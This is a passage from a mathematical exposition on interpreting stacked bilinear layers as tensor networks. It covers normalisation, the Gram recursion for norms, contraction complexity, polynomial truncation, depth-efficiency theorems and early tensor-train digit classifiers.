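The number of paths grows faster than with bilinear layers, since every product now has five factors. A layer with H heads turns T paths into T + HT⁵. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no other layers between them. One layer has 9 paths and two have 472,401, not counting the extra terms from the biases in the queries and keys. That is too many to inspect individually, even though the model has fewer than three million parameters. The larger-core description still works if we write the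 skip term as 1·1·1·1·x_p, so that it also has five factors.

### Normalisation

Everything so far assumes that the network adds and multiplies but never divides. Transformers usually do divide. The common method is RMSNorm, which *MXNorm* (2026) defines by

RMSNorm(x)_i = γ_i x_i / r(x), where r(x) = √((x1² + … + xd²)/d).

Here r(x) is the root mean square of the vector's entries, and the γ_i are learned weights. In the usual "pre-norm" arrangement, the network applies RMSNorm to the input of each attention or feed-forward layer, while the skip connection carries x unnormalised.

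RMSNorm isn't a polynomial, because its output stays bounded however large x becomes, while any non-constant polynomial grows without bound in some direction. Riggs used RMSNorm in the 500-million-parameter models mentioned earlier and claimed in 2026 that it can be treated as a tensor network, but left the explanation to a forthcoming publication.

*TPLA* (2025) writes RMSNorm as multiplication by a diagonal matrix that contains 1/r for each token, which may be what the claim means. This matrix depends on the input, so it isn't a fixed core. If input-dependent matrices were allowed, a ReLU layer would also be a tensor network, because it can be written as multiplication by a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that depend on the input.

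A second reading is more promising. If a bilinear layer has no biases, both of its factors contain the same 1/r, and their product contains 1/r². *Flash normalization* (2024) uses this to move the division to the layer's output, in order to save computation. With the weights γ merged into L and R, the layer with its skip connection becomes

x + B(x, x)/m(x) = (m(x)x + B(x, x))/m(x),

where m(x) = r(x)² is the mean of the squared entries. The square root has gone, and what remains is a quotient of two polynomials, each of which a tensor network can represent. The small constant that many implementations add to m(x), to avoid dividing by zero, doesn't change this.

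One can continue through the next layer by keeping track of the numerator and the denominator separately. Write the first layer's output as N/m, where N = m(x)x + B(x, x) has degree 3. Normalising the output cancels its denominator, because N/m and N point in the same direction, so the second layer adds B²(N, N)/m(N). Over a common denominator, the result is

(m(N)N + m(x)B²(N, N))/(m(x)m(N)),

with degree 9 above the line and degree 8 below. In general, L layers give a numerator of degree 3^L and a denominator of degree 3^L − 1, compared with a single polynomial of degree 2^L when there is no normalisation. For ten layers that is 59,049 instead of 1,024.

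So a bias-free stack of bilinear layers with RMSNorm is a quotient of two tensor networks. The claim is defensible in that weaker sense, but not under the definition used here, in which contracting fixed cores with copies of the input gives the output directly. Even the quotient form fails if the layer adds biases b and c after normalisation, because the cross terms c ⊙ (Lx)/r and b ⊙ (Rx)/r contain a single 1/r, which brings back the square root. Bilinear attention has the same problem because x_s appears three times, and 1/r(x_s)³ is an odd power. *Flash normalization* has a version of this problem in ordinary attention, where the vectors that a head copies still need their own normalisation. Riggs's models also normalised the queries and keys separately, and Riggs accepts that this step is not a tensor network.

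RMSNorm's division matters so much because of skip connections. In a plain bilinear stack without biases, dividing a layer's input by r multiplies the final output by a positive number, so the same class still gets the highest score. With a skip connection, the division changes the balance between paths. Doubling x doubles the skip term but leaves B(x, x)/m(x) unchanged, so larger inputs give the skip path more weight. Without normalisation, larger inputs give more weight to the high-degree paths.

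The simplest way to keep the network polynomial is to divide by a fixed number c, as Dooms and colleagues did in their classifier. Dividing the input to a bilinear layer, but not its skip connection, gives x + B(x, x)/c², which only rescales B. But c doesn't change for an unusually large input, so it protects less against activations that grow from layer to layer.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compromise in their language model by normalising only once, after the last attention layer. They divide the vectors at all positions by the root mean square of the first token's vector. This number changes with the first token, but it divides every score in the sequence equally, so it cannot change which next token scores highest. All the layers before the normalisation still compute a polynomial.

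## What can be computed without writing out the coefficients?

The composition rule gives every coefficient of a stack of bilinear layers, but even a modest network has far too many to list. Suppose the input has d numbers plus a constant 1, and the stack has degree n. Each of the tensor's n input indices takes d + 1 values, so each output has (d + 1)^n entries. Many entries multiply the same term, because x1x2 = x2x1. Counting each term once leaves (d + n)!/(d! n!) coefficients per output, the number of ways to choose n factors from d + 1 inputs when repeats are allowed and order doesn't matter.

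The digit classifier that Dooms and colleagues trained has three bilinear layers of width 256. With d = 256 and 256 hidden units per layer, the counts are:

| | 1 layer (n = 2) | 2 layers (n = 4) | 3 layers (n = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tensor entries per output** | 66,049 | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| **Distinct terms per output** | 33,153 | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 5.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| **Weights in L, R and D** | 197,120 | 394,240 | 591,360 |

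At four bytes each, the coefficients of a single output of the three-layer stack would fill about 2,100 terabytes.

Computing any one entry takes little work, however. The entry is the tree's output when each leaf receives a vector with a 1 in the position given by its index and zeros elsewhere. For C_1122 in the running example, the first two leaves receive (1, 0) and the other two receive (0, 1). The symmetrised first layer turns these into (1, 0) on the left and (−1, 0) on the right, and the second layer combines them into −1, as in the table of sixteen entries. With three layers, this takes seven core evaluations. A whole coefficient can take longer, since a term with eight different inputs still has 315 entries that may differ after symmetrising each layer.

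### The Gram recursion

We can answer many questions using only a total over all the entries, such as a tensor's squared norm or the inner product of two tensors (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries). Building on work by Dooms and colleagues, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute both recursively, without writing out the full tensor.

Let one network have layer tensors A¹ and A², and the other B¹ and B². Take output k of the first and output l of the second, apply the composition rule to both, and sum the products of their entries:

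G²_kl = Σ_abce A²_kab B²_lce (Σ_i1i2 A¹_a,i1i2 B¹_c,i1i2)(Σ_i3i4 A¹_b,i3i4 B¹_e,i3i4).

The sums over the leaves split into two brackets because, in a tree, each leaf hangs from only one core. Both brackets are entries of the same matrix, G¹_ac = Σ_ij A¹_a,ij B¹_c,ij, which contains the inner products between the first-layer outputs of the two networks. Therefore

G²_kl = Σ_abce A²_kab G¹_ac G¹_be B²_lce.

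A third layer would use G² in the same way. Starting from the identity matrix, G⁰ = I, the general step is

Gⁱ = Aⁱ(Gⁱ⁻¹ ⊗ Gⁱ⁻¹)Bⁱ,

where one copy of Gⁱ⁻¹ joins the left inputs of the two cores and the other copy joins their right inputs. These are Gram matrices, and the trace of the last one is the inner product of the two networks. Comparing a network with itself gives its squared norm. All the cores at one level of the tree are copies, so each level needs only one Gram matrix, and L steps deal with all 2^L leaves.

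For bilinear layers the step needs only matrix operations. Let L, R and D be the weights of a layer in the first network, L′, R′ and D′ those of the same layer in the second, and G the Gram matrix from the layer below. Compute four matrix products,

LL = L G L′ᵀ, RR = R G R′ᵀ, LR = L G R′ᵀ, RL = R G L′ᵀ,

then two elementwise products and a final multiplication by D and D′:

next G = ½ D(LL ⊙ RR + LR ⊙ RL)D′ᵀ.

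The second elementwise product is the first with L′ and R′ swapped, so averaging the two symmetrises the second network's layer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the first network's layer then does not need to be symmetrised too, because swapping both inputs of G ⊗ G changes nothing.

The printed algorithm leaves out the ½. Each Gram matrix enters the next step twice, so the error compounds, and the result is too large by a factor of 2 after one layer, 8 after two and 128 after three. The factor cancels in a cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by both norms, but it doesn't cancel in the norm itself.

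The running example is small enough to check by hand. Its first layer has rows (1, −1) and (2, 0) in L, rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) in R, and D = I. Comparing it with itself gives

LL ⊙ RR = [[4, 2], [2, 4]] and LR ⊙ RL = [[0, −2], [−2, 0]],

so G¹ = [[2, 0], [0, 2]]. The second layer has L = (1, −1), R = (1, 1) and D = 1. Now LL = 4, RR = 4 and LR = RL = 0, and G² = ½(16 + 0) = 8. The table of sixteen entries gives the same answer directly, since eight of them are 1 or −1 and the rest are zero.

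Without symmetrisation, the same weights give a squared norm of 48 for the same polynomial. Symmetrising each layer removes that excess, but the norm still depends on which network represents the polynomial. The other network for this polynomial, (x1² + x2²)² − 2(2x1x2)², has a squared norm of 20 by the same recursion. The fully symmetric tensor has the smallest norm of all the tensors for a polynomial, and its squared norm here is 8.

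If every width is h, the products LG and RG take h³ multiplications each, multiplying them by L′ᵀ and R′ᵀ takes 4h³ more, and D and D′ᵀ take another 2h³. That makes about 8h³ per layer, or 400 million for three layers of width 256, roughly as many as it takes to run the network on 700 inputs. Skip connections add little to this if we write them into larger cores. Layers that multiply more projections need more computation, because with r projections the step takes r² matrix products and a sum of r! elementwise products. For five projections, that is 25 matrix products and a sum of 120 elementwise products.

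### Why trees are easy to contract

The order of the sums greatly affects the number of operations, even within one step of the recursion. With full cores in place of L, R and D, looping over all six indices of the formula for G² takes about h⁶ operations. Summing first over a, then over b, then over c and e together takes about 3h⁴, which matches the h⁴ scaling that Dooms and colleagues give for their Gram matrices. For h = 256, these two methods take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ and 1.3 × 10¹⁰ operations, compared with 1.3 × 10⁸ using the factored weights.

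Summing over a shared index merges two tensors into one that keeps all their other indices. In a tree, merging can start at the leaves, so that each step produces a tensor with few indices. In a network with many loops, every order of merging may at some step produce a tensor with too many indices to store.

Markov and Shi, in *Simulating quantum computation by contracting tensor networks*, made this precise using treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. Every tree has treewidth 1, a single loop has treewidth 2, and an m-by-m grid has treewidth m. They proved that treewidth determines the minimum computation needed for contraction, which grows exponentially with treewidth. *Tensor Contraction with ZX Calculus, a Graph-Theoretic Approach* (2026) gives the exponent for contracting one bond at a time. With n bonds of dimension h, the best sequence takes on the order of n·h^(w+1)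 operations, where w is the treewidth of the line graph, a graph with one vertex for each bond and an edge wherever two bonds meet at a core. For a tree of three-legged cores, w is 2, so the factor h^(w+1) is h³, the number of operations needed to apply a full core to two vectors.

Joining two trees at their leaves creates loops. If both trees have the same shape, however, each core can be paired with its counterpart, turning the network into a single tree with two bonds in place of each original bond. Each step of the contraction then involves at most four indices, so the computation scales as h⁴. If the trees group the leaves differently, the cores no longer pair up and this saving may be lost.

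For general networks, finding the best contraction order is NP-hard, and some networks are hard to contract in any order. The lecture notes *Hand-waving and Interpretive Dance* (2016) illustrate the second point with graph colouring. They put a connecting tensor, like the one that joins L, R and D, at each vertex of a graph, so that all the indices at a vertex must agree. Each edge has a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones everywhere else. If the q index values represent colours, each colouring of the vertices contributes 1 if all neighbours differ and 0 otherwise, so contracting the network counts the valid colourings. On a tree with V vertices, working from the leaves gives q(q − 1)^(V−1), since the root can have any colour and every other vertex any colour except its parent's. On an arbitrary graph, even deciding whether a valid colouring with three colours exists is NP-complete.

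Schuch, Wolf and colleagues proved in *The computational complexity of PEPS* that contracting arbitrary tensor networks is #P-complete, meaning as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Computing the norm exactly is #P-hard even on a regular two-dimensional grid, as *Nonstabilizerness of quantum tensor network states is intractable in two dimensions* (2026) recounts. *Positive bias makes tensor-network contraction tractable* (2024) notes that exact contraction stays #P-hard for typical grids with random entries. Norms are thus easy to compute because of the tree structure, and storing a tensor compactly as a network doesn't guarantee this.

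### Dropping high-degree terms

The most direct way to get a smaller polynomial, which would be easier to read, is to drop the terms above some degree m. Let P_k be the tensor of the terms of degree k. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, those terms contribute at most ‖P_k‖‖x‖^k to the output, so the error is at most the sum of these bounds over the dropped degrees. This error bound is useful if the inputs have a known maximum norm and the bounds are small at that norm.

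Truncating by degree, which keeps only the terms up to some degree m, fails for large inputs. For the two-layer network with skip connections, whose polynomial is x + 2x² + 2x³ + x⁴, keeping only x + 2x² loses 1.7% of the output at x = 0.1, half of it at x = 1, and 98% at x = 10. The same happens in any network whose highest-degree part, of degree n > m, is nonzero in some direction. Scaling an input in that direction by s multiplies this part by sⁿ, while the kept terms grow no faster than s^m, so for large enough s they are a negligible fraction of the output. In a stack without skip connections or biases, all terms have the highest degree, so truncation leaves nothing.

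The Gram recursion can measure how much of the norm lies at each degree. Replace G⁰ = I with a diagonal matrix that has 1 for the constant and t for every other input. An entry with k ordinary inputs among its indices now contributes t^k times its square, so the recursion returns a polynomial in t whose coefficients are the squared norms at each degree. For the example it is

t/4 + 3t²/4 + t³ + t⁴.

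The linear term has a squared norm of ¼ because its coefficient of 1 is spread over four entries of ¼. At degree 2, full symmetrisation would give ⅔ instead of ¾. Setting t to the square of a typical input size weights the degrees for inputs of that size. For a three-layer stack, running the recursion at nine values of t is enough to recover all the coefficients.

If the input distribution is known, refitting the low-degree terms to make up for the missing ones can give a better approximation than truncation. Suppose x in the example follows a standard normal distribution. The quadratic with the smallest mean squared error is then 8x² + 7x − 3, whereas truncation leaves 2x² + x. The refitted quadratic has an error of 48, compared with 165 for truncation, and the variance of the output is 225.

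*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for such fits to networks with one hidden layer, including ReLU networks, when the inputs are Gaussian. Quadratic fits to a ReLU classifier of handwritten digits explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs on artificial data with the same means and covariances as the real digit classes. Removing from the images the four directions most important to the linear fit reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%, so those directions also mattered to the original network.

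But their method does write out the coefficients, which limits it to low degrees. With 784 pixels there are 307,720 products of two inputs, so the exact fit would need a covariance matrix with 9.5 × 10¹⁰ entries. They avoided this by first fitting under the assumption that the pixels are independent standard normals, then adjusting the fit by gradient descent on samples. They consider degree 2 the highest feasible for networks with tens of thousands of internal values.

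Truncation by degree is more convenient when each degree has its own weights. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) trains polynomial classifiers that monitor a language model's activations for safety, and stops the evaluation at a chosen degree, which saves computation but reduces accuracy somewhat. In a bilinear stack, the same weights contribute to many degrees, so removing a degree doesn't remove a set of weights.

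### Dropping paths

One can also keep only some of the paths through a network with skip connections. In a bias-free bilinear network, keeping the paths with the fewest multiplications is the same as truncating by degree, because each use of a bilinear core adds one factor, so a path that uses cores k times has degree k + 1. Layers that are small compared with the skip connections have the same effect on this truncation as small inputs. If f is the original network, multiplying all its bilinear tensors by ε gives a network that computes f(εx)/ε.

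Choosing paths by the layers they pass through can separate paths of the same degree. For example, B²(B¹(x, x), B¹(x, x)) and B³(x, B²(x, B¹(x, x))) both have degree 4, but a limit of two layers would keep only the first, because the second passes through three.

Dooms and colleagues use a kind of path truncation to interpret their classifier. Since products with the constant dominate the first two layers, they trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image through these products alone. This ignores every path in which the first two layers multiply two features, and reduces a polynomial of degree up to 8 to a quadratic. The resulting patterns look like digits, which is encouraging but doesn't measure the error. The ignored part may also be larger than their figure of about 90% of the norm suggests, because squared norms add up, not the norms themselves. If the constant products have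 90% of a core's norm, the rest has √(1 − 0.81), or 44% of the norm. If the figure refers to the squared norm, the rest has 32% of the norm.

The Gram recursion could measure what such a truncation discards. Setting the unwanted entries of the cores to zero gives a second network A′ with the same tree as the original A, and

‖A − A′‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖A′‖² − 2⟨A, A′⟩,

which takes three runs of the recursion. This includes any cancellation between the dropped paths without listing them, at least where symmetrising each layer is enough to reveal it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest comparing individual paths in this way as a next step, but have not yet done so.

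Some evidence suggests that composed paths matter for certain tasks. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) trained ten-layer transformers with bilinear layers to infer a function from examples in their input. In one version, each bilinear layer could multiply only the original inputs, not the products that earlier layers had computed. That version failed to learn a cubic function effectively. Since the restriction applied throughout training, the experiment doesn't measure how much removing these paths from a trained network would hurt its performance.

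Reducing the bond dimension discards directions between layers instead of terms or paths. All degrees up to 2^L can survive, so the approximation can grow as fast as the original for large inputs. Dooms and colleagues bound its error as a fraction of the whole tensor's norm, but a small error in the tensor does not guarantee a small error in the output. If E is the difference between the original and approximate tensors, the outputs differ by at most ‖E‖‖(1, x)‖ⁿ, where n = 2^L. For a three-layer stack n is 8, so doubling the length of (1, x) makes this bound 256 times larger.

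## Can a deep network's polynomial be rewritten as a small shallow one?

A single bilinear layer is easy to read because it is a flat list of products. A stack of degree n would be almost as easy to read if we could rewrite it with one hidden layer, whose units each multiply n linear functions of the input. For the running example this works, since

x1⁴ − 6x1²x2² + x2⁴ = (x1 − ax2)(x1 + ax2)(x1 − bx2)(x1 + bx2),

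with a = √2 + 1 and b = √2 − 1. One hidden unit is enough. For most deep networks the list is enormously longer, as researchers first proved for a closely related architecture.

### Convolutional arithmetic circuits

*On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (Cohen, Sharir and Shashua, 2015) introduced convolutional arithmetic circuits. Such a circuit takes N inputs, for example N patches of an image, and applies the same M functions f_1 to f_M to each one. It then alternates between a linear map, which mixes the numbers at each position (called channels), and product pooling, which multiplies neighbouring positions together, channel by channel. A final linear map produces the scores. An ordinary convolutional network would use ReLU and take maxima or averages instead of products.

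Every score has the form

h(x_1, …, x_N) = Σ A_d1…dN f_d1(x_1) f_d2(x_2) … f_dN(x_N),

in which each term takes one number from each patch. The coefficients form a tensor A of order N with M^N entries.

The shallow circuit has one hidden layer with Z channels and multiplies all N positions at once. Each channel is a product of N linear functions, one per patch, so the weights give a CP decomposition of A with Z terms. The deep circuit multiplies positions two at a time, so it has log₂N hidden layers. Its weights give a hierarchical Tucker decomposition, a tensor network whose cores form a tree with the tensor's indices at the leaves. A general hierarchical Tucker decomposition can also multiply different channels together, and Cohen and colleagues say their proof extends easily to that case.

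Turning a shallow circuit into a deep one takes only Z channels per layer and at most about NZ² extra weights. Turning a deep circuit into a shallow one requires a much larger circuit.

### The depth-efficiency theorem

Let r be the number of channels in the first hidden layer of the deep circuit, and let m be the smaller of r and M. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for almost all weights of the deep circuit, A has CP rank at least m^(N/2), so a shallow circuit needs at least that many channels to compute the same score. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy the bound with probability one. The bound still holds if all positions in a layer of the deep circuit share the same weights. If f_1 to f_M are linearly independent, a shallow circuit with fewer channels cannot approximate the score arbitrarily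 well.

Earlier work had mostly found particular functions that favour depth. This theorem covers nearly every function that the deep circuit can compute.

With eight patches, ten functions, and ten channels in every layer, the shallow circuit needs at least 10⁴ channels. To compute one score, it needs at least 810,000 weights, while the deep circuit has 1,410. With sixteen patches, the bound rises to 10⁸ channels.

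One circuit of this kind multiplies four dot products,

(u1·u2)(u3·u4)(u5·u6)(u7·u8),

where u1 to u8 are the lists of ten numbers from the eight patches. Each dot product is a sum of ten terms, so multiplying out gives 10⁴ terms. There might seem to be room for a cleverer rewriting with fewer, but the proof rules it out.

The proof uses matricisation, which reshapes a tensor into a matrix by grouping its indices into rows and columns. Here the odd-numbered indices label the rows and the even-numbered ones label the columns. An outer product of N vectors becomes a matrix of rank 1, so a sum of Z such products becomes a matrix of rank at most Z. The rank of the matrix is therefore a lower bound on the tensor's CP rank.

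In the deep circuit, this rank grows quickly. The coefficients for patches 1 and 2 alone form an M-by-M matrix, which has rank m for almost all weights. The next layer multiplies this pair by the pair of patches 3 and 4. Matricising the result gives the Kronecker product of the two matrices, which contains every entry of one times every entry of the other. Its rank is the product of their ranks, m². Each further layer squares the rank, so in the example it goes from 10 to 100 to 10,000. For the four dot products, the final matrix is the 10,000-by-10,000 identity.

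Each layer also adds up several such products, which might cancel and lower the rank. The rank drops only if certain determinants, which are polynomials in the weights, are all zero. A polynomial that is nonzero for one choice of weights is zero only on a set of zero volume, and the circuit with the four dot products gives a choice for which at least one determinant is nonzero.

A more general version of the theorem gives the cost of removing only some of the layers. If k layers are missing from a full-depth circuit, the last hidden layer of the shorter one needs at least m^(2^k) channels. For sixteen patches and ten channels, the full circuit has four hidden layers:

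| Hidden layers kept | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Channels needed in the last one** | 10² | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |

### What changes with ReLU

Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions*, asked whether depth matters as much in ordinary convolutional networks. Since a ReLU network has no coefficient tensor, they fixed M patches, tabulated the network's output for all M^N ways of filling the N positions with them, and rearranged the table into a matrix.

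With ReLU and average pooling, a shallow network's table has rank at most 2, however many channels it has, because its output is a function of the odd positions plus a function of the even ones. The deep network's table has rank at most 2M^(N/4), which is 200 in the example with eight patches, compared with 10,000 with product pooling. So neither network can compute every function, even with unlimited width.

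Max pooling doesn't have this limitation, and some deep networks that use it need very wide shallow equivalents. The lower bound is m^(N/2) · 2/(MN), or 250 channels in the example. But depth efficiency no longer holds almost everywhere, because for a set of weights with positive volume, a shallow network with a single channel computes the same function as the deep one. This can happen when one branch is larger than the other for every input. The maximum then ignores the smaller branch, even after small changes to the weights, whereas a product depends on both.

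Cohen and Shashua argue that this collapse becomes rarer as the number of channels grows. They support this with simulations for eight positions but do not prove it. They also conjecture that arithmetic circuits would outperform ReLU networks if there were good methods for training the circuits. Their theorems only weakly support this conjecture, because the theorems concern which functions a network can represent, not which ones it learns or which ones are useful.

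### Which inputs can a network correlate?

The inputs can also be split into groups other than odd and even positions. For any split into two groups, the rank of the corresponding matrix measures how far the function is from being separable. At rank 1, the function is a product of a function of one group and a function of the other. Physicists use the same matrix for a quantum state of N particles, where its singular values determine the entanglement between the groups.

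Levine, Yakira and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement*, used this connection to find which correlations a circuit can represent. They drew the circuit as a tensor network in which each layer's bond dimension is its number of channels. Separating two groups of inputs requires cutting some of the bonds, and the rank is at most the product of the cut bonds' dimensions. The tightest such bound comes from the min-cut, the cut with the smallest product. They show that the rank reaches this bound under fairly general conditions on the widths.

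For the circuit with eight patches and ten channels, the bounds are:

| Groups | Bonds cut | Maximum rank |
|---|---|---|
| **1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, 6, 7, 8** | 1 | 10 |
| **1, 2, 5, 6 and 3, 4, 7, 8** | 2 | 100 |
| **1, 3, 5, 7 and 2, 4, 6, 8** | 4 | 10,000 |

This circuit can represent much richer dependence between neighbouring patches than between the two halves of the image. Raising the limit for the two halves would require adding channels to both of the last two hidden layers, because the narrower one sets the limit. The odd–even limit depends only on the number of functions and the width of the first hidden layer. Levine and colleagues also report experiments that extend these findings to networks with ReLU and max pooling.

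The limits change if a network uses the same input more than once. *Quantum Entanglement in Deep Learning Architectures* (2018) models overlapping convolutions and deep recurrent networks by duplicating the inputs. In a two-dimensional system of N particles, overlapping convolutions need only about √N parameters to produce entanglement that grows with a region's volume. A shallow recurrent network, which doesn't duplicate its inputs, can only produce entanglement that grows with the region's boundary.

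In a stack of bilinear layers, every leaf receives the whole input, which is the extreme case of duplication. Dividing the leaves into two groups therefore doesn't divide the image into two parts. The min-cut still limits the rank of the tree's tensor, but it doesn't directly limit which pixels the network can correlate.

### From circuits to stacked bilinear layers

A bilinear stack unfolded into a tree has the same structure as a deep arithmetic circuit, with L on each left branch and R on each right branch. Repeating the weights across the tree doesn't weaken the theorem, because shared weights correspond to the special case L = R, and one case with nonzero determinants is enough. So for almost all weights, the tensor from the composition rule has CP rank at least m^(n/2), where m is now the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of hidden units in the first layer.

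Unfortunately, this is a bound for the tensor and not for the polynomial. With the running example's original weights, the odd–even matrix is the Kronecker product of

[[1, −1], [−1, −1]] and [[1, 3], [−1, −1]].

Both have rank 2, so the tensor has CP rank at least 4. Yet the polynomial needs only one hidden unit, as the factorisation at the start shows. A shallow network only has to reproduce the polynomial, so it can use a different tensor. The relevant results therefore concern polynomials and their fully symmetric tensors.

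Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, studied networks whose layers raise each hidden unit to a fixed power. Bilinear layers differ little from squaring layers, because

uv = ¼(u + v)² − ¼(u − v)²

replaces each bilinear hidden unit with two squares. With a single hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum of powers of linear functions. The smallest number of powers that suffices is the symmetric rank of the polynomial's tensor.

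Kileel and colleagues note that their networks do not correspond to the hierarchical Tucker decompositions used for arithmetic circuits. The difference is that their formula for the coefficients symmetrises the tensor after building it up layer by layer, much as in the hierarchical Tucker tree. Symmetrising allows the shallow form to be smaller than one would expect from the tree's tensor.

### Counting dimensions

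Kileel and colleagues measure a network's expressive power by the dimension of the set of polynomials it can compute, which is the number of independent ways that changing the weights can change the function. One of their example networks has two inputs, two squared hidden units and three outputs. It has 10 weights, and its three quadratic outputs have 9 coefficients in total. But multiplying a hidden unit's input weights by c and dividing its output weights by c² doesn't change the function. This removes one degree of freedom per hidden unit, so the dimension is 10 − 2 = 8. The dimension is less than 9 because the three outputs are combinations of only two squares, so they are always linearly dependent.

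The same count, weights minus hidden units, is an upper bound on the dimension at any depth. Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues proved in *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (2024) that networks with layers of equal width reach their maximum dimension, even with squaring layers. *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* (2025) calls a network's set of polynomials defective when its dimension is lower than expected, and treats this as a sign of redundant parameters.

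For one hidden layer and one output, the Alexander–Hirschowitz theorem gives the exact dimension. Sums of Z nth powers of linear functions in d variables have dimension equal to the smaller of dZ and the number of coefficients in the polynomial, except for some quadratics and four other cases. One exception is Z = 5 for fourth powers in three variables. The five linear functions have 15 coefficients in total and the polynomial also has 15, but the sums have dimension less than 15.

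By this theorem, a typical polynomial of degree 8 in 256 variables needs at least 2 trillion powers. We cannot apply this figure to a deep network of width 256, because the polynomials such networks compute are a tiny subset of all those of degree 8. We can instead compare the dimensions of the sets of polynomials that deep and shallow networks compute. For three squaring layers with 256 inputs, 256 outputs and 256 units in each hidden layer, the dimension is 261,376. For a shallow network with the same inputs and outputs and Z hidden units that each compute an eighth power, it is at most 511Z, so the shallow network needs at least 512 hidden units to match almost any of these deep networks. This bound is valid but very weak, because it comes from counting parameters and doesn't use how the polynomials are built.

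### A stronger bound for polynomials

Matricisation gives a much stronger bound if we apply it to the fully symmetric tensor, with half of the input indices as rows and half as columns. A power of one linear function becomes a matrix of rank 1. A product of eight linear functions becomes, after symmetrisation, a matrix of rank at most 70, because each row is a combination of products of four of the eight functions, and there are 70 ways to choose four.

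Now take a three-layer bilinear stack that computes

(x1² + x2² + … + xd²)⁴.

The first layer adds up the squares with d hidden units, and each later layer squares the result, so three layers compute (x·x)⁴. Averaging (u·x)⁸ over all unit vectors u gives a positive multiple of this polynomial, since the average has degree 8 and doesn't change when x is rotated. Its matrix is therefore a positive multiple of the average of vvᵀ, where v lists all products of four entries of u. If a polynomial g of degree 4 has coefficient vector c, then c·v = g(u), and the average of (c·v)² is the average of g(u)², which is positive unless g is zero everywhere. The rank is therefore the number of distinct terms of degree 4, which is (d + 3)!/(4!(d − 1)!). For two layers, the same argument gives d(d + 1)/2.

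With d = 256, a shallow network for the same polynomial needs at least this many hidden units:

| | 2 layers (degree 4) | 3 layers (degree 8) |
|---|---|---|
| **Powers of one linear function** | 32,896 | 183 million |
| **Products of different linear functions** | 5,483 | 2.6 million |

The determinant argument extends these bounds to almost all bilinear stacks with 256 inputs and at least 256 hidden units per layer. Biases and skip connections don't weaken the bounds, because they add only terms of lower degree. Three such layers of width 256 have about 590,000 weights, while a shallow network with 2.6 million products of eight linear functions has more than 5 billion.

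Deep networks save space only for the special polynomials that they can build in stages. Any family of networks whose polynomials have the full dimension must have at least as many weights as the polynomial has coefficients. Kileel and colleagues searched for the narrowest such networks with two inputs and squaring layers. At degree 128, one of them has hidden widths 3, 4, 5, 7, 7, 6 and 2, which gives it 178 weights for a polynomial with 129 coefficients. If any layer has width 2d − 2, where d is the number of inputs, a sufficiently deep network can never reach the full dimension, however wide its other layers are.

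### Trained networks need not be typical

A generic deep network therefore cannot be written as a short flat list of terms, so an exact analysis has to keep the layered form. But a trained network's weights are not random. Even if training noise keeps the exact rank at its maximum, most of the terms may be too small to matter.

Cohen and Shashua point out that matricisation also bounds the approximation error. If a shallow network's matrix has rank at most k, its squared distance from the deep network's matrix is at least the sum of the squares of that matrix's singular values, excluding the k largest. For the product of four dot products, all 10,000 singular values are 1, so a list of 5,000 terms misses at least half of the squared norm. If each dot product instead weights its ten terms by 1, ½, ¼ and so on, the exact rank is still 10,000, but the 126 largest terms contain 99% of the squared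 norm.

The lower bounds assume that the shallow network must match the deep one on every input, including inputs that never occur. If the network receives only vectors of length 1, for example, then (x1² + … + xd²)⁴ always equals 1, and a constant can replace the 183 million powers.

So the theorems rule out a short exact list for almost all weights, but a particular trained network may still have a short approximate one. Such a list can be hard to find, since even computing a tensor's rank is NP-hard in general. It is often more practical to keep the tree and check whether only a few directions matter at each bond after training.

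## What did earlier tensor-network classifiers and generative models achieve?

Physicists have long reduced the bonds of tensor networks to their most important directions. Steven White's density matrix renormalization group, introduced in 1992, does this for chains of quantum particles, and by 2016 researchers were adapting it to machine learning. They used matrix product states, which mathematicians call tensor trains. These are tensor networks whose cores form a chain, the simplest setting for working out which directions one can remove from a bond while changing the whole tensor the least.

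### Classifying images with a chain

Stoudenmire and Schwab (2016), in *Supervised Learning With Quantum-Inspired Tensor Networks*, trained a chain to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They turned each pixel x, which runs from 0 for white to 1 for black, into the vector

φ(x) = (cos(πx/2), sin(πx/2)).

This vector always has length 1. White becomes (1, 0) and black becomes (0, 1). The score for digit ℓ is

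f_ℓ(x) = Σ W^ℓ_s1…sN φ_s1(x_1) φ_s2(x_2) … φ_sN(x_N),

where each index s_k takes two values. Cohen and colleagues' arithmetic circuits compute scores of the same form, with patches in place of pixels.

Stoudenmire and Schwab shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels, which still leaves W with 2^196, or about 10^59, entries per digit. If every pixel is black or white, all the factors are 0 or 1, and the score is a single entry of W. An unrestricted W would therefore be a lookup table with a separate score for every such image.

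The chain restricts W by writing each entry as a product of matrices,

W_s1…sN = A_1[s1] A_2[s2] … A_N[sN].

Each pixel has a core made of two m-by-m matrices, A_k[1] and A_k[2], where m is the bond dimension. The matrices at the two ends are a row and a column, so the product would be a single number, but one core has an extra index for the digit, which makes the result a list of ten scores. To score an image, one weights each pixel's two matrices by cos(πx_k/2) and sin(πx_k/2), adds them, and multiplies the sums along the chain. This takes on the order of m² operations per pixel.

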